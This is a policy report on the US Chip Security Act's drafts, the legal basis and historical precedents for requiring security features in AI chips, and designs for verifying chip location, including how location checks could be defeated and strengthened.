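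The later deadlines in the June timetable could delay stronger features by up to a year. If the president signed a bill with that timetable on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by 29 July 2027, propose regulations by 27 September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The first study of stronger features would be due at the end of 2028, and any requirement based on it could come as late as the end of 2030. Under the May 2025 timetable, a bill signed on the same day would have required location verification by the end of June 2027 and any stronger features by the end of 2029. Rehman made the same objection about delay to the March text, which could also take about four years to produce stronger features.

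The change from "shall" to "may" matters more than the extra year. Under the May 2025 text, Commerce had to act within two years of the study. Once acting is optional, those two years look more like the period in which Commerce is allowed to act. The June text softens this by requiring a new assessment every year for three years, each of which would open a new two-year period, but Commerce could still let every period pass without acting.

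### How an export rule reaches the factory

An export condition can affect what factories make even if it doesn't regulate manufacture. A chip designer normally sells the same processor at home and abroad. A second version would need its own masks, tests and stock, and the designer would have to forecast sales of each version. If exported chips had to contain a particular security circuit, putting it in every chip would usually be cheapest.

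Export requirements carry over to domestic chips best when the feature is in the hardware, and much less well when it is in firmware. The designer can load one firmware image on chips for export and another on chips for domestic buyers, or ship the same image with location checks switched off at home. Designers will also split a product line when enough money is at stake, as Nvidia did when it built slower models for China to stay under US performance limits. The spillover therefore depends on what Commerce requires, and the later drafts steer it towards the options with the least spillover. The August 2025 text did not oblige Commerce to mandate any "hardware-based" location mechanism. The June 2026 text narrows this exclusion slightly, to location mechanisms that require "physical changes to hardware". Commerce could still require exporters to use the keys and secure circuits that today's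 chips already have.

Under these exclusions as worded, nothing in the act directs Commerce to impose such requirements, but Commerce is not prohibited from imposing them. The June text leaves the department's other powers intact. A future administration could try to require a hardware feature under general export-control law, but it could not claim that Congress had ordered it to.

The May 2025 text required a chip to have its security mechanism before any transfer within a foreign country. Read literally, this might have applied when a foundry in Taiwan handed finished AI dies to a nearby packaging company, before anyone had loaded keys or firmware. That would have been close to a condition of manufacture, and nearly impossible to obey. The July 2025 redraft removed the problem by clarifying that the requirements need not apply to a company that fabricates chips unless it also designs them.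 The June 2026 text keeps that exemption, which covers TSMC when it makes Nvidia's processors. The exemption would not cover a company like Intel when it makes chips of its own design.

Foundries could still have to supply information. The June text allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, and to demand the necessary details from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture or sale. Such a registry would also be useful for a manufacturing condition, since an inspector could compare it with a foundry's output. Rehman argues that Congress should require Commerce to keep one because the records could later help to verify a treaty.

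The sponsors have described the bill in stronger terms than its text supports. In *UNANIMOUS*, a press release on the committee vote, Huizenga said it would require "advanced chip manufacturers to implement technical security measures". "Manufacturers" here has to mean designers such as Nvidia, and the measures need not be technical if Commerce accepts audits or attestations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) kept closer to the bill's purpose, which is to provide confidence that exported chips do not end up with the Chinese military.

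Neither the act nor the foundry rule covers chips that stay in the United States. Even the act's first version applied only to exports and to movements to or within foreign countries, so the final shipment of a processor from Taiwan to an American data centre would not have triggered it. The June text explicitly rules out any requirement on covered products in the United States. The act would therefore do almost nothing to verify AI development in American data centres, unless designers chose to leave the export features switched on in chips used there.

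Export conditions are legally easier to impose than conditions on manufacture. The Congressional Budget Office noted that exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence and have no presumption that they will get one, so new conditions on the licence do not count as a mandate on private companies under the US law that requires Congress to be told what mandates cost. The only mandate it found was a requirement that companies without a licence hand over information, which it expected to cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. A condition on manufacture would be harder to treat this way, because American companies do not need an export licence to make a chip and install it in the United States.

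The budget office's figures also show that it expected the government to do little checking. It estimated that the committee's version would need ten more full-time staff, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each, or about $12 million in total by 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate has no separate item for testing chips or attacking their security features in a laboratory. A duty based on company attestations would not need that work.

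### Whether the industry could comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsors had said in May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed.

One of those sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, during technical discussions, that the company could implement the measures. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which cites an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

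Foster's account is second-hand, and he is a politician who wants the bill to pass, but inventing it would be risky because Nvidia could contradict him. The bigger problem is that "this" could refer to several tasks. Sending an auditor to a data centre is plainly possible. Having the chip's existing firmware send a signed reply to a server that times it is a modest engineering job. Keeping that reply trustworthy when the chip's owner can physically tamper with the chip to deceive the server is much harder, and Foster's account does not show that Nvidia was promising that.

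The association and Foster could therefore both be right. A location check could work in a trial and still be untested across hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them held by people who want it to fail. The dispute also matters less for the 2026 texts than it did for the first one, because they require only techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law and let Commerce accept audits if pings don't work. The association's objection applies most strongly to a requirement to put a location check in every chip, which Congress has moved away from.

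Nvidia already sells software with some of the required functions. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. The tool suggests that collecting location data from working chips is practical when the customer cooperates, which smugglers presumably would not do.

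America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, also recommended that federal agencies work with industry to explore using new and existing features to verify the location of advanced AI chips. That supports the sponsors' claim that there was something to build on, but the plan did not tell companies to adopt any of these features.

Another objection is that security features can make chips less secure. A channel that lets an outsider query or control a chip gives hackers another target, and a flaw in it could affect every chip of the same model. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that built-in backdoors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile states, and compared them with the Clipper chip, a failed US encryption scheme of the 1990s. The May 2025 bill required its study of stronger features to examine whether they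 would introduce new vulnerabilities.

The sponsors responded by narrowing what the act could require. Since July 2025, their drafts have included a clause stating that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). The clause also covers mechanisms that would undermine the chip's cybersecurity. The June 2026 text changed "undermine" to "meaningfully undermine", which allows some added risk.

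Location tracking can pose less of a security risk than a kill switch. A chip that only signs replies to timing requests does not have to accept commands, so an attacker who broke into that channel would gain much less than one who could switch off a data centre. The attacker might still learn where the chips are, and the firmware that produces the replies could have bugs. Whether the added risk is acceptable depends on the design, so a general clause in a statute cannot settle it.

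The narrowing also made enforcement harder. A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but without a way to disable it, the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Under the June text, the government would have to penalize the people involved under ordinary export law, and they may be in a country where it cannot reach them.

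## Legal authority and earlier laws requiring features in devices

Export rules don't cover chips that a company makes and uses in the United States. To regulate those, the government would need power over manufacture, import or domestic sale. No existing statute clearly lets an American agency require a safety feature in every AI chip. Congress could pass one, as it did for televisions, and earlier device mandates give some idea of how such a law might fare.

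### What existing powers cover

The US government mostly controls chips through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the act covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Within that scope, the government can impose extensive requirements, such as the US laboratory tests it requires for H200 chips bound for China. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes using the same powers to offer a reward: some buyers could import more chips if the Bureau of Industry and Security had certified the chips as "High Security".

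BIS could try to extend the act to chips meant for American use. For example, it might allow a foundry to deliver chips to packaging companies in Taiwan only if they include a required feature, even when the finished chips are going to Texas. But BIS would be using a law about foreign threats to set terms for American buyers. Courts would probably be sceptical, since the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The condition also wouldn't cover chips made and packaged in Arizona.

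Import law has the same gap for American-made chips. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In January 2026 President Trump used it to impose the 25% tariff on H200 chips that enter the country for inspection. Chips for US data centres are exempt. The Congressional Research Service considers the tariff's legality debatable, because its purpose may be to charge for export licences. A ban on importing chips without a security feature would at least regulate imports, but it is unclear whether the power to "adjust" imports covers how a product is designed.

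The president also has emergency powers, which the Institute for Law & AI's memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviews. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions involving a foreign country or national, and the emergency must come wholly or largely from abroad. It therefore fits an order placed with a Taiwanese foundry much better than a sale between two American companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials for national defence, so in theory the government could reserve scarce chips for companies that meet licensing requirements. The memo calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act, and no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization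 Act of 2026* describes a bill to extend them by five years.

Requiring the features through federal procurement is legally easier. The president can attach conditions to federal contracts if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing, and courts apply that test leniently. The conditions could also bar contractors from dealing with companies that don't meet them, which the Institute for Law & AI considers novel but likely to hold up in court. Since the largest cloud companies are federal contractors, such a rule could cover many of the chips used in America.

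Congress has already used procurement law to restrict certain chips, although the restriction depends on who made them. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) summarises a proposed rule that, from 23 December 2027, would bar agencies from buying products containing chips made by three Chinese manufacturers, including SMIC. Agencies could keep the equipment they already have, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026).

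The Institute for Law & AI concludes that a robust system for licensing AI hardware would almost certainly need new legislation. Congress has the constitutional power to pass it because chips are goods in interstate and foreign commerce. It could adapt the wording of Section 302 of the Communications Act, which forbids anyone to make, import, sell or ship devices that break the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) rules on radio interference. A similar provision for AI chips would cover those made in or imported into the United States, including chips that a company designs for its own data centres. Regulating chips shipped from Taiwan to a third country would still depend on US export jurisdiction or Taiwanese law.

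### The V-chip and the broadcast flag

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress required televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to include the V-chip, a circuit that lets viewers block programmes by rating. Congress directed the FCC to write the rules and applied the requirement to sets shipped between states or manufactured in the United States, which made it a condition of manufacture. The condition was easy to meet because broadcasters could send ratings in the same unseen part of the picture signal that already carried captions. The FCC gave manufacturers until July 1999 to fit the V-chip in half of their models and until January 2000 to fit it in the rest.

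Manufacturers tested their own sets and kept records for the FCC. That was enough because anyone could check the result by setting a block and changing the channel, and manufacturers had no reason to cheat. The requirement is still in force. It put the circuit into televisions but had much less effect on what children watched, since few people used the feature. In a 2004 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, 15% of parents said they had ever used it.

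The FCC tried to require another television feature in 2003, this time without a specific instruction from Congress. Film studios and broadcasters feared that viewers would copy digital programmes and share them online. The FCC ordered that digital receivers made from 1 July 2005 recognise the "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that would stop the device from redistributing the programme. It also set up an interim process for approving the technologies that manufacturers could use.

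Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the FCC's broadcast flag rule, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005), less than two months before it was due to take effect. The FCC had relied on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, which it can use only if the subject falls within its general powers and the rule helps it carry out a duty Congress has given it. Its general powers covered receivers only while they were receiving a broadcast. The flag affected receivers only after the broadcast was complete, so the rule failed the first condition.

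The FCC had acknowledged that it might never have used its jurisdiction over manufacturers in this way before, and one commissioner who voted for the broadcast flag rule had doubted whether the agency had the power to adopt it. When the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule, it contrasted it with a 1962 act in which Congress had explicitly let the FCC require televisions to receive UHF channels, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Television "Broadcast Flag" Regulations* (2005) notes. According to Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag*, Congress would then have had to give the FCC the authority or enact the flag itself. Congress did neither, and the FCC deleted the rules in 2011. Courthouse News reported that the same court later threw out an FCC order on devices for receiving pay television for similar reasons.

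A BIS rule on chips made for domestic use would be open to the same challenge, because BIS's power is over exports. The FCC likewise had power over broadcasts but tried to regulate what a device did after the broadcast. Such a mistake can also waste manufacturers' time, as in the flag case, where they had spent a year and a half preparing for a rule that never applied.

### California's microstamping law

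Microstamping engraves a tiny code on a pistol's firing pin, which stamps the code onto each cartridge case when the gun fires. Police who find a case at a crime scene could then trace the pistol. California passed a law requiring microstamping in 2007. The law took effect in 2013, when the state certified that patents no longer restricted the technology.

California had a strong legal basis for requiring microstamping in handguns. It was already an offence there to manufacture or sell an "unsafe" handgun, and the state kept a roster of approved models, as California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 452* (2023) notes. Certified laboratories had to test each new model before it was added to the roster, and after 2013 new semiautomatic pistols also had to microstamp. Manufacturers stopped submitting new models. The heads of Ruger and Smith & Wesson told courts that the technology could not do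 what the law required, according to the gun site Pew Pew Tactical. *Microstamping for New Handguns*, from the campaign group Everytown, blames inaction by the industry.

Pistols already on California's roster stayed legal without microstamping, so manufacturers could keep selling old models in the state. Developing the feature would mainly have helped the state enforce a law they opposed. In 2018 the state's supreme court rejected the argument that the law should be struck down because compliance was impossible. The law therefore stayed in place for a decade without any microstamping pistol joining the roster.

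In 2023 a federal judge temporarily blocked the feature requirements of California's handgun roster in a Second Amendment case, *Boland v. Bonta*. AI chips have no comparable constitutional protection, so feature requirements for them would not face the same problem.

California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* describes the law that replaced this one later that year, which takes effect in stages. The state first had to find that microstamping works, which it did in July 2025. It then sets performance standards, licenses makers of microstamping parts after tests in certified laboratories, and offers grants or contracts to supply the parts to manufacturers and dealers at a reasonable cost. By 1 July 2027, it must decide whether the parts or pistols with the feature are commercially available. The duty on dealers begins on 1 January 2028 only if they are, and it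 covers pistols made or delivered to dealers from that date.

This is a better order of events, although the state's finding that an engraved pin can mark a cartridge case is still disputed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, sent Congress a review that conflicts with it, according to Justin Trump's *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*, an article on a hobby site. Bearing Arms' *California Attorney General Declares Microstamping Is Viable* (2025), from a site that opposes gun control, adds that owners can replace the firing pin. Whether the mark survives an owner who wants to remove it is a separate question, and would be the more important one for an AI chip.

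### Chips for the Pentagon

The US Defense Department has spent two decades trying to buy chips it can trust. In 2004 it began paying IBM for access to a "trusted foundry" with security-cleared staff. IBM later paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip business. The programme continues under a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries worth up to $3.13 billion, according to the Department of Defense.

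The trusted-supplier model protects secrets well but covers only part of what the Pentagon buys. A panel of 27 experts found that most of the Pentagon's chips are ordinary commercial products that do not come through trusted suppliers (Coleman, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, 2023). The most advanced accredited process was GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process, and the department had no plan to accredit anything finer. AI chips use much finer processes. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) goes further, arguing that the programme cut the department off from the leading edge.

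The panel also thought the department had been protecting the wrong part of the process. It judged mask-making and wafer fabrication the steps least vulnerable to tampering, and put the highest risks in design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration. For an AI chip rule, this suggests that an inspector at the foundry would miss the stages more open to tampering, such as when engineers design the security circuit or load its keys.

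Congress tried a broader approach in section 224 of the defence act for fiscal year 2020 (*Public Law 116–92, Sec. 224*, 2019). The defence department had to set standards for trusted supply chains by January 2021. From January 2023, every chip it bought had to meet them unless compliant chips were unavailable or prohibitively expensive. The standards were to cover matters such as where a chip is made, who owns the company and who has access during production. They could not be military standards that specify individual features.

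Congress had a practical reason for that limit. The Pentagon accounts for only about 1% of demand, according to a Department of Defense presentation, so a supplier could refuse to make a special version. Manufacturers could not avoid a condition on all AI chips by turning down one customer.

The Department of Defense (DoD) missed the 2021 deadline. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) attributes the delay to difficulty developing new procedures, the pandemic and staff turnover. The National Security Agency (NSA) had also declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its capacity in time. Slides from the Department of Defense (2023) show that officials were still planning the standards in January 2023, when the purchasing requirement took effect.

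The replacement was meant to rest on "quantifiable assurance", which uses factory data to look for signs of interference, such as an unexplained delay to a batch. Coleman found this promising but concluded that assurance can only be evaluated from evidence, not measured. The Department of Defense's current policy, in *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), uses the term "evidence-based assurance" instead and lets buyers use accredited suppliers, this kind of evidence or other approved methods. The Pentagon could not settle on one test for its own chips in five years, so a civilian regulator should not expect to write one for AI chips in 180 days.

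### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires security checks before sale on hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

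Annex I contains the security requirements. A product must, for example, have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, protect itself against unauthorised access and be able to receive security updates. How a manufacturer shows compliance depends on the type of product:

| Category | Chips it includes | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Chips outside the lists below | The manufacturer |
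| Annex III, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers and custom chips with security-related functions | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Annex III, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | An outside body |
| Annex IV | Smartcards, secure elements and similar devices | An outside body, or a certification scheme if the Commission requires one |

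These categories could be useful for an AI chip rule because they match the strictness of the check to the security a product is meant to provide. A separate guarantee processor, which watches an AI chip's data traffic, might count as a tamper-resistant microprocessor and need an outside assessment. The AI chip itself is harder to classify. The act classifies products by their core function, and a product does not move into the stricter category just because it contains a listed component.

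The EU's Cyber Resilience Act protects a product's users from attackers, but an AI chip rule would also have to stop users from tampering with the safety feature. Annex I of the act does not require proof of location or a usage meter, and its requirement that products process only the data they need could count against a chip that reports on its owner. The act's duties begin when a manufacturer places a product on the EU market, so they would probably not apply to a chip that a cloud company designs and keeps for its own use. The EU could adapt the act to AI chips, but it would have to add requirements and cover chips that are never sold.

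### The Clipper chip and the charge of a backdoor

Opponents of chip security laws often compare them to the Clipper chip. The White House announced it in April 1993 as an encryption chip for telephones that would keep out eavesdroppers but let the police listen with legal authorisation. The NSA designed it around a secret cipher. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. Five outside cryptographers reviewed the cipher, and representatives of both agencies were to be present when a contractor loaded the keys in a secure facility.

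No statute required anyone to use the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones. The Commerce Department made it a voluntary federal standard in 1994, and the administration hoped government purchases would establish it in the market. Few private buyers wanted a telephone whose encryption keys the government held, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years.

The chip also had a technical flaw. Each call began with a block of data from which the police could recover that call's key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories pointed out that a random block had a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing, and that finding one that passed would take about 42 minutes on average. Users could then encrypt their calls without giving the police access. The flaw let owners defeat the required feature but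 did not let hackers listen to calls, and defeat by the owner is also the most serious risk for a rule requiring safety features in AI chips.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the Nvidia post that makes the comparison, David Reber also argues that government backdoors undermine users' confidence. There is some support for this in PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*, which reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Nvidia denied that they did, and no law required such a feature, but the suspicion alone was a commercial problem.

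CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that a location check is nothing like Clipper. The check places the chip within about 50 miles and cannot read the owner's data or see what the chip is computing. It needs only a software update, and companies would hold the results unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group overstates its case when it says the bill forbids kill switches, since the clause only limits what the act directs Commerce to require. Its privacy argument is convincing, though, because revealing a chip's rough location exposes far less than Clipper, which let someone else decrypt a conversation.

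The reply works less well for a manufacturing condition. The group defends the check partly because the chip's owner would control the software. NVIDIA also accepts optional software that the user controls, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But a check that the owner controls is weak when the owner is the smuggler. A feature that the owner cannot switch off is more useful to a regulator, and someone else must control it.

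How well the comparison with Clipper fits therefore depends on the feature. A licence check could let whoever signs the licences stop a data centre, a power that Clipper never gave anyone. A usage meter is partly comparable. It need not read any data, but detailed readings could show when a company is training a model, as the CAIS Action Fund says power records already can.

### Why some mandates lasted

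| Mandate | Legal authority | Was the technology ready? | What buyers thought | Who controlled the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Voluntary standard | Partly; users could evade it | Most rejected it | Government agencies |
| V-chip | Explicit statute | Yes | Most ignored it | The household |
| Broadcast flag | Inferred by the FCC | Largely | Many objected | Broadcasters |
| Microstamping | Explicit statute | Disputed | Many objected | The manufacturer installed it; owners could remove it |
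| Trusted defence chips | Explicit purchasing law | Only for older processes | The buyer wanted it | Cleared or accredited suppliers |

Of these five features, only the V-chip became standard across a whole market. It had a clear statute and simple technology, and it left control with the owner. Five cases are too few to tell which of these factors mattered most, but microstamping shows that a clear statute is not enough, and the broadcast flag shows that a rule without one can fail even when manufacturers can comply.

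Congress could pass a statute requiring safety features in AI chips, as it did for the V-chip, but the V-chip's other advantages would be hard to copy. The V-chip did not need protection from a determined, well-funded owner, and a parent who left it off harmed no one else's interests. Buyers of AI chips may accept a feature that lets them import more chips or win government contracts, but they have little reason to want a meter for its own sake.

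Chip designers could not rely on an exemption for existing models for as long as gun makers could, because a pistol from 2012 still sells, while an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years. A premature mandate would therefore be more dangerous for chips, since a requirement that nobody could meet would stop new ones altogether. California's revised law suggests a way to reduce this risk, which is to start the requirement only after certified laboratories have tested the feature and companies can buy it at a reasonable price. Designers who opposed the rule could then delay it by not developing the feature, so the government would probably have to fund some of the development.

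## Designs for proving where a chip is

A location check needs less new engineering than most other safety features a government might require of AI chips. Advanced chips on sale today contain a private key and a circuit that can sign with it, so most designs add only software and a network of servers. Brass and Aarne set out the approach in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and later proposals build on it.

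### Timing a signed reply

The method adds a timer to remote attestation. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and times the signed reply. If the signature is valid, the landmark uses the elapsed time to calculate how far away the chip could be at most, since no signal travels faster than light.

The distance between the chip and the landmark cannot exceed v × t / 2, where v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 ms, the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark.

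If the landmark is in Singapore, that reply rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a chip there would need at least 26 ms to answer. It also rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, at about 2,000 km.

Brass and Aarne illustrated the method with measured internet delays between Japan and China. A chip in Tokyo would answer a landmark in Osaka in about 9.3 ms, which puts it within 933 km and rules out China. Part of North Korea is within that distance, but its internet connections are too poor for such a quick reply. A chip in Shanghai would take about 48.5 ms, which allows for any distance up to 4,848 km. With that result, the chip could be inside or outside China, and the regulator would have to investigate.

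### Why the owner can add delay but not remove it

An owner can delay a chip's reply or send it through a distant relay, but both enlarge the circle of possible locations. The owner cannot make a signal arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen cannot reply to Singapore within 10 ms. Brass and Aarne therefore recommend setting a fixed time limit and treating a chip as suspect until it replies within that limit.

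A late reply is weak evidence of where the chip is, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

Some designs try to locate chips more precisely by measuring how slow the network usually is. An unsigned brief, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that landmarks first measure the delays between one another and fit a curve relating delay to distance, with about 95% of the measurements below it. The curve gives smaller circles than the speed of light does, but it doesn't guarantee that the chip is inside them. An owner could lease dark fibre, meaning spare cable that carries no other traffic, and make the chip look closer than it is by returning replies faster than the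 curve assumes. Brass and Aarne estimate that leasing a strand between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a large smuggling operation could afford.

The simple formula still works for dark fibre, because light travels no faster in a private cable than in a public one. Radio and laser signals, however, can travel at close to 300 km per millisecond. If a cautious regulator used that figure, a 10 ms reply to Singapore would show that the chip was within 1,500 km, which still rules out China. But the test would fail to clear more chips that are in permitted places. Based on some experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen in more than half of cases, unless the landmarks were closer or better calibrated.

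Satellite positioning is far more precise, to between 3 and 100 metres, but it is easier to fake. The chip calculates its position from unencrypted radio signals and reports it, so an owner can feed it false signals. Researchers built equipment for this attack for about $200. Satellite signals also often fail to get through data centre walls. The unsigned brief suggests using authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites as a supplement, which would require owners to install antennas.

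Internet (IP) addresses are even weaker evidence of location. Databases map them to places, but Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* that a virtual private network or proxy easily disguises them. A proxy in Singapore gives a chip in Shenzhen a Singaporean address, but it cannot shorten the time a signal takes to travel to Shenzhen and back.

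### What has to be true for the check to work

The check locates whatever holds the key. If someone extracts the key from a chip, a small computer in Singapore can respond in place of a processor running in Shenzhen, and commercial devices have a mixed record of keeping such keys secret. The same problem can arise without an attack on the chip, because AI chips usually cannot manage an internet connection themselves and rely on an ordinary processor in the same server. According to the unsigned brief, that processor must pass on the AI chip's signatures without being able to make them.

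Landmarks also have to be close enough to the chip. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the limit on the chip's distance, whether the delay comes from a cable, a router or the chip computing a signature. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a design for checking where websites are hosted, cites earlier measurements of about 5 ms of delay at the edge of the network, which would add 500 km. Congestion can only add time, so the brief recommends taking around twenty measurements and keeping the fastest.

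The landmarks must be honest as well. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of them moved a device's apparent location by about 700 km. To counter this, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) has participants sign their timing messages and calculates locations in a way that tolerates a large share of dishonest participants. Operators can also make mistakes. In an experiment described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of 169 measuring stations reported a physically impossible reply time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place.

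Finally, failing to answer a location check must have a consequence, or a smuggler can simply block the check. But legally held chips also fail to answer when they are in transit, in a warehouse or broken. In one study of 1,056 data-centre chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 a year. If a regulator accepted an owner's word that a chip had broken, smugglers could make the same claim, so owners would have to hand over dead chips or otherwise account for them.

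### Inspections, returned chips and registries

Before location checks, a company could track its chips by having employees watch the production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is expensive and open to abuse. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compared newer methods that a government could introduce within about a year. They rated delay checks, on-site inspections and random return requests as highly effective, and video inspections as moderately effective.

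| Method | What a good result shows | How an owner could cheat | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay check | The device holding the chip's key is within a certain distance now | Extract the key or take over landmarks | Works only when the chip is installed and online |
| On-site inspection | Particular chips are in the building that day | Dummy servers with copied labels | Slow and labour-intensive |
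| Video inspection | The same, as seen through a camera | Staged or AI-generated video | Easier to fake than a visit |
| Random return request | The owner can deliver a named chip within a day or two | Replicas or swapped serial numbers | Needs trained staff and secure storage nearby |
| Registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | False entries or unreported resales | Needs another method to confirm the entries |

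Replicas can fool on-site inspectors, even though inspection seems like the most reliable method. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro sent real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors switch on a sample of the chips and check that each can produce a signed reply, which a replica could not do. This check would rely on the same built-in key as a landmark's check.

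In a return request, the regulator picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or another secure office. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing, 30 random requests would include at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The deadline is weaker evidence of location than a fast ping, because a courier could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore in a day. To reduce that risk, Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established shipping company.

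The registry strengthens the other methods. Mobile networks already do something similar, checking each phone's unique number against a list of stolen phones. A chip registry would record each chip's identifier, its buyer and the country where it should be. A smuggler in Kaliningrad would then need chips registered nearby, for example in Gdańsk, whereas without a registry any chip would do if its location seemed plausible for some permitted country. An inspector could also use the registry to notice that two owners have reported the same chip, or that a chip has never come online.

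*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the most detailed comparison of costs. It recommends a central system of delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explained the method in an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The team judged five types of method by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only delay checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. This result comes from a model rather than a trial on real smuggled chips, but it held across a very wide range of assumptions.

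### Cost estimates and working software

In 2024 Brass and Aarne estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They thought several dozen landmark servers at most would be enough to tell whether chips were outside restricted countries. Their very tentative figures were $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those rates, fifty servers would cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million over three years.

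Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Avellar and Grunewald use the same range and add up to $1 million for developing the firmware. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Even the highest figure is small for Nvidia, whose net income exceeded $65 billion in one recent quarter. These estimates don't establish what it would cost to investigate the chips that fail.

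The basic technique has worked on real hardware. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 that used rented Google servers as landmarks, which suggests that a dedicated network is unnecessary. Avellar and Grunewald describe the H100 prototype as rudimentary. In the cloud GPU experiment, round-trip times ruled out nine of eleven false data-centre locations and were consistent with the true one. Two false locations also remained possible, since the method excludes places and does not pinpoint a chip. Both results provide little evidence of how well the technique works against an owner who is trying to cheat.

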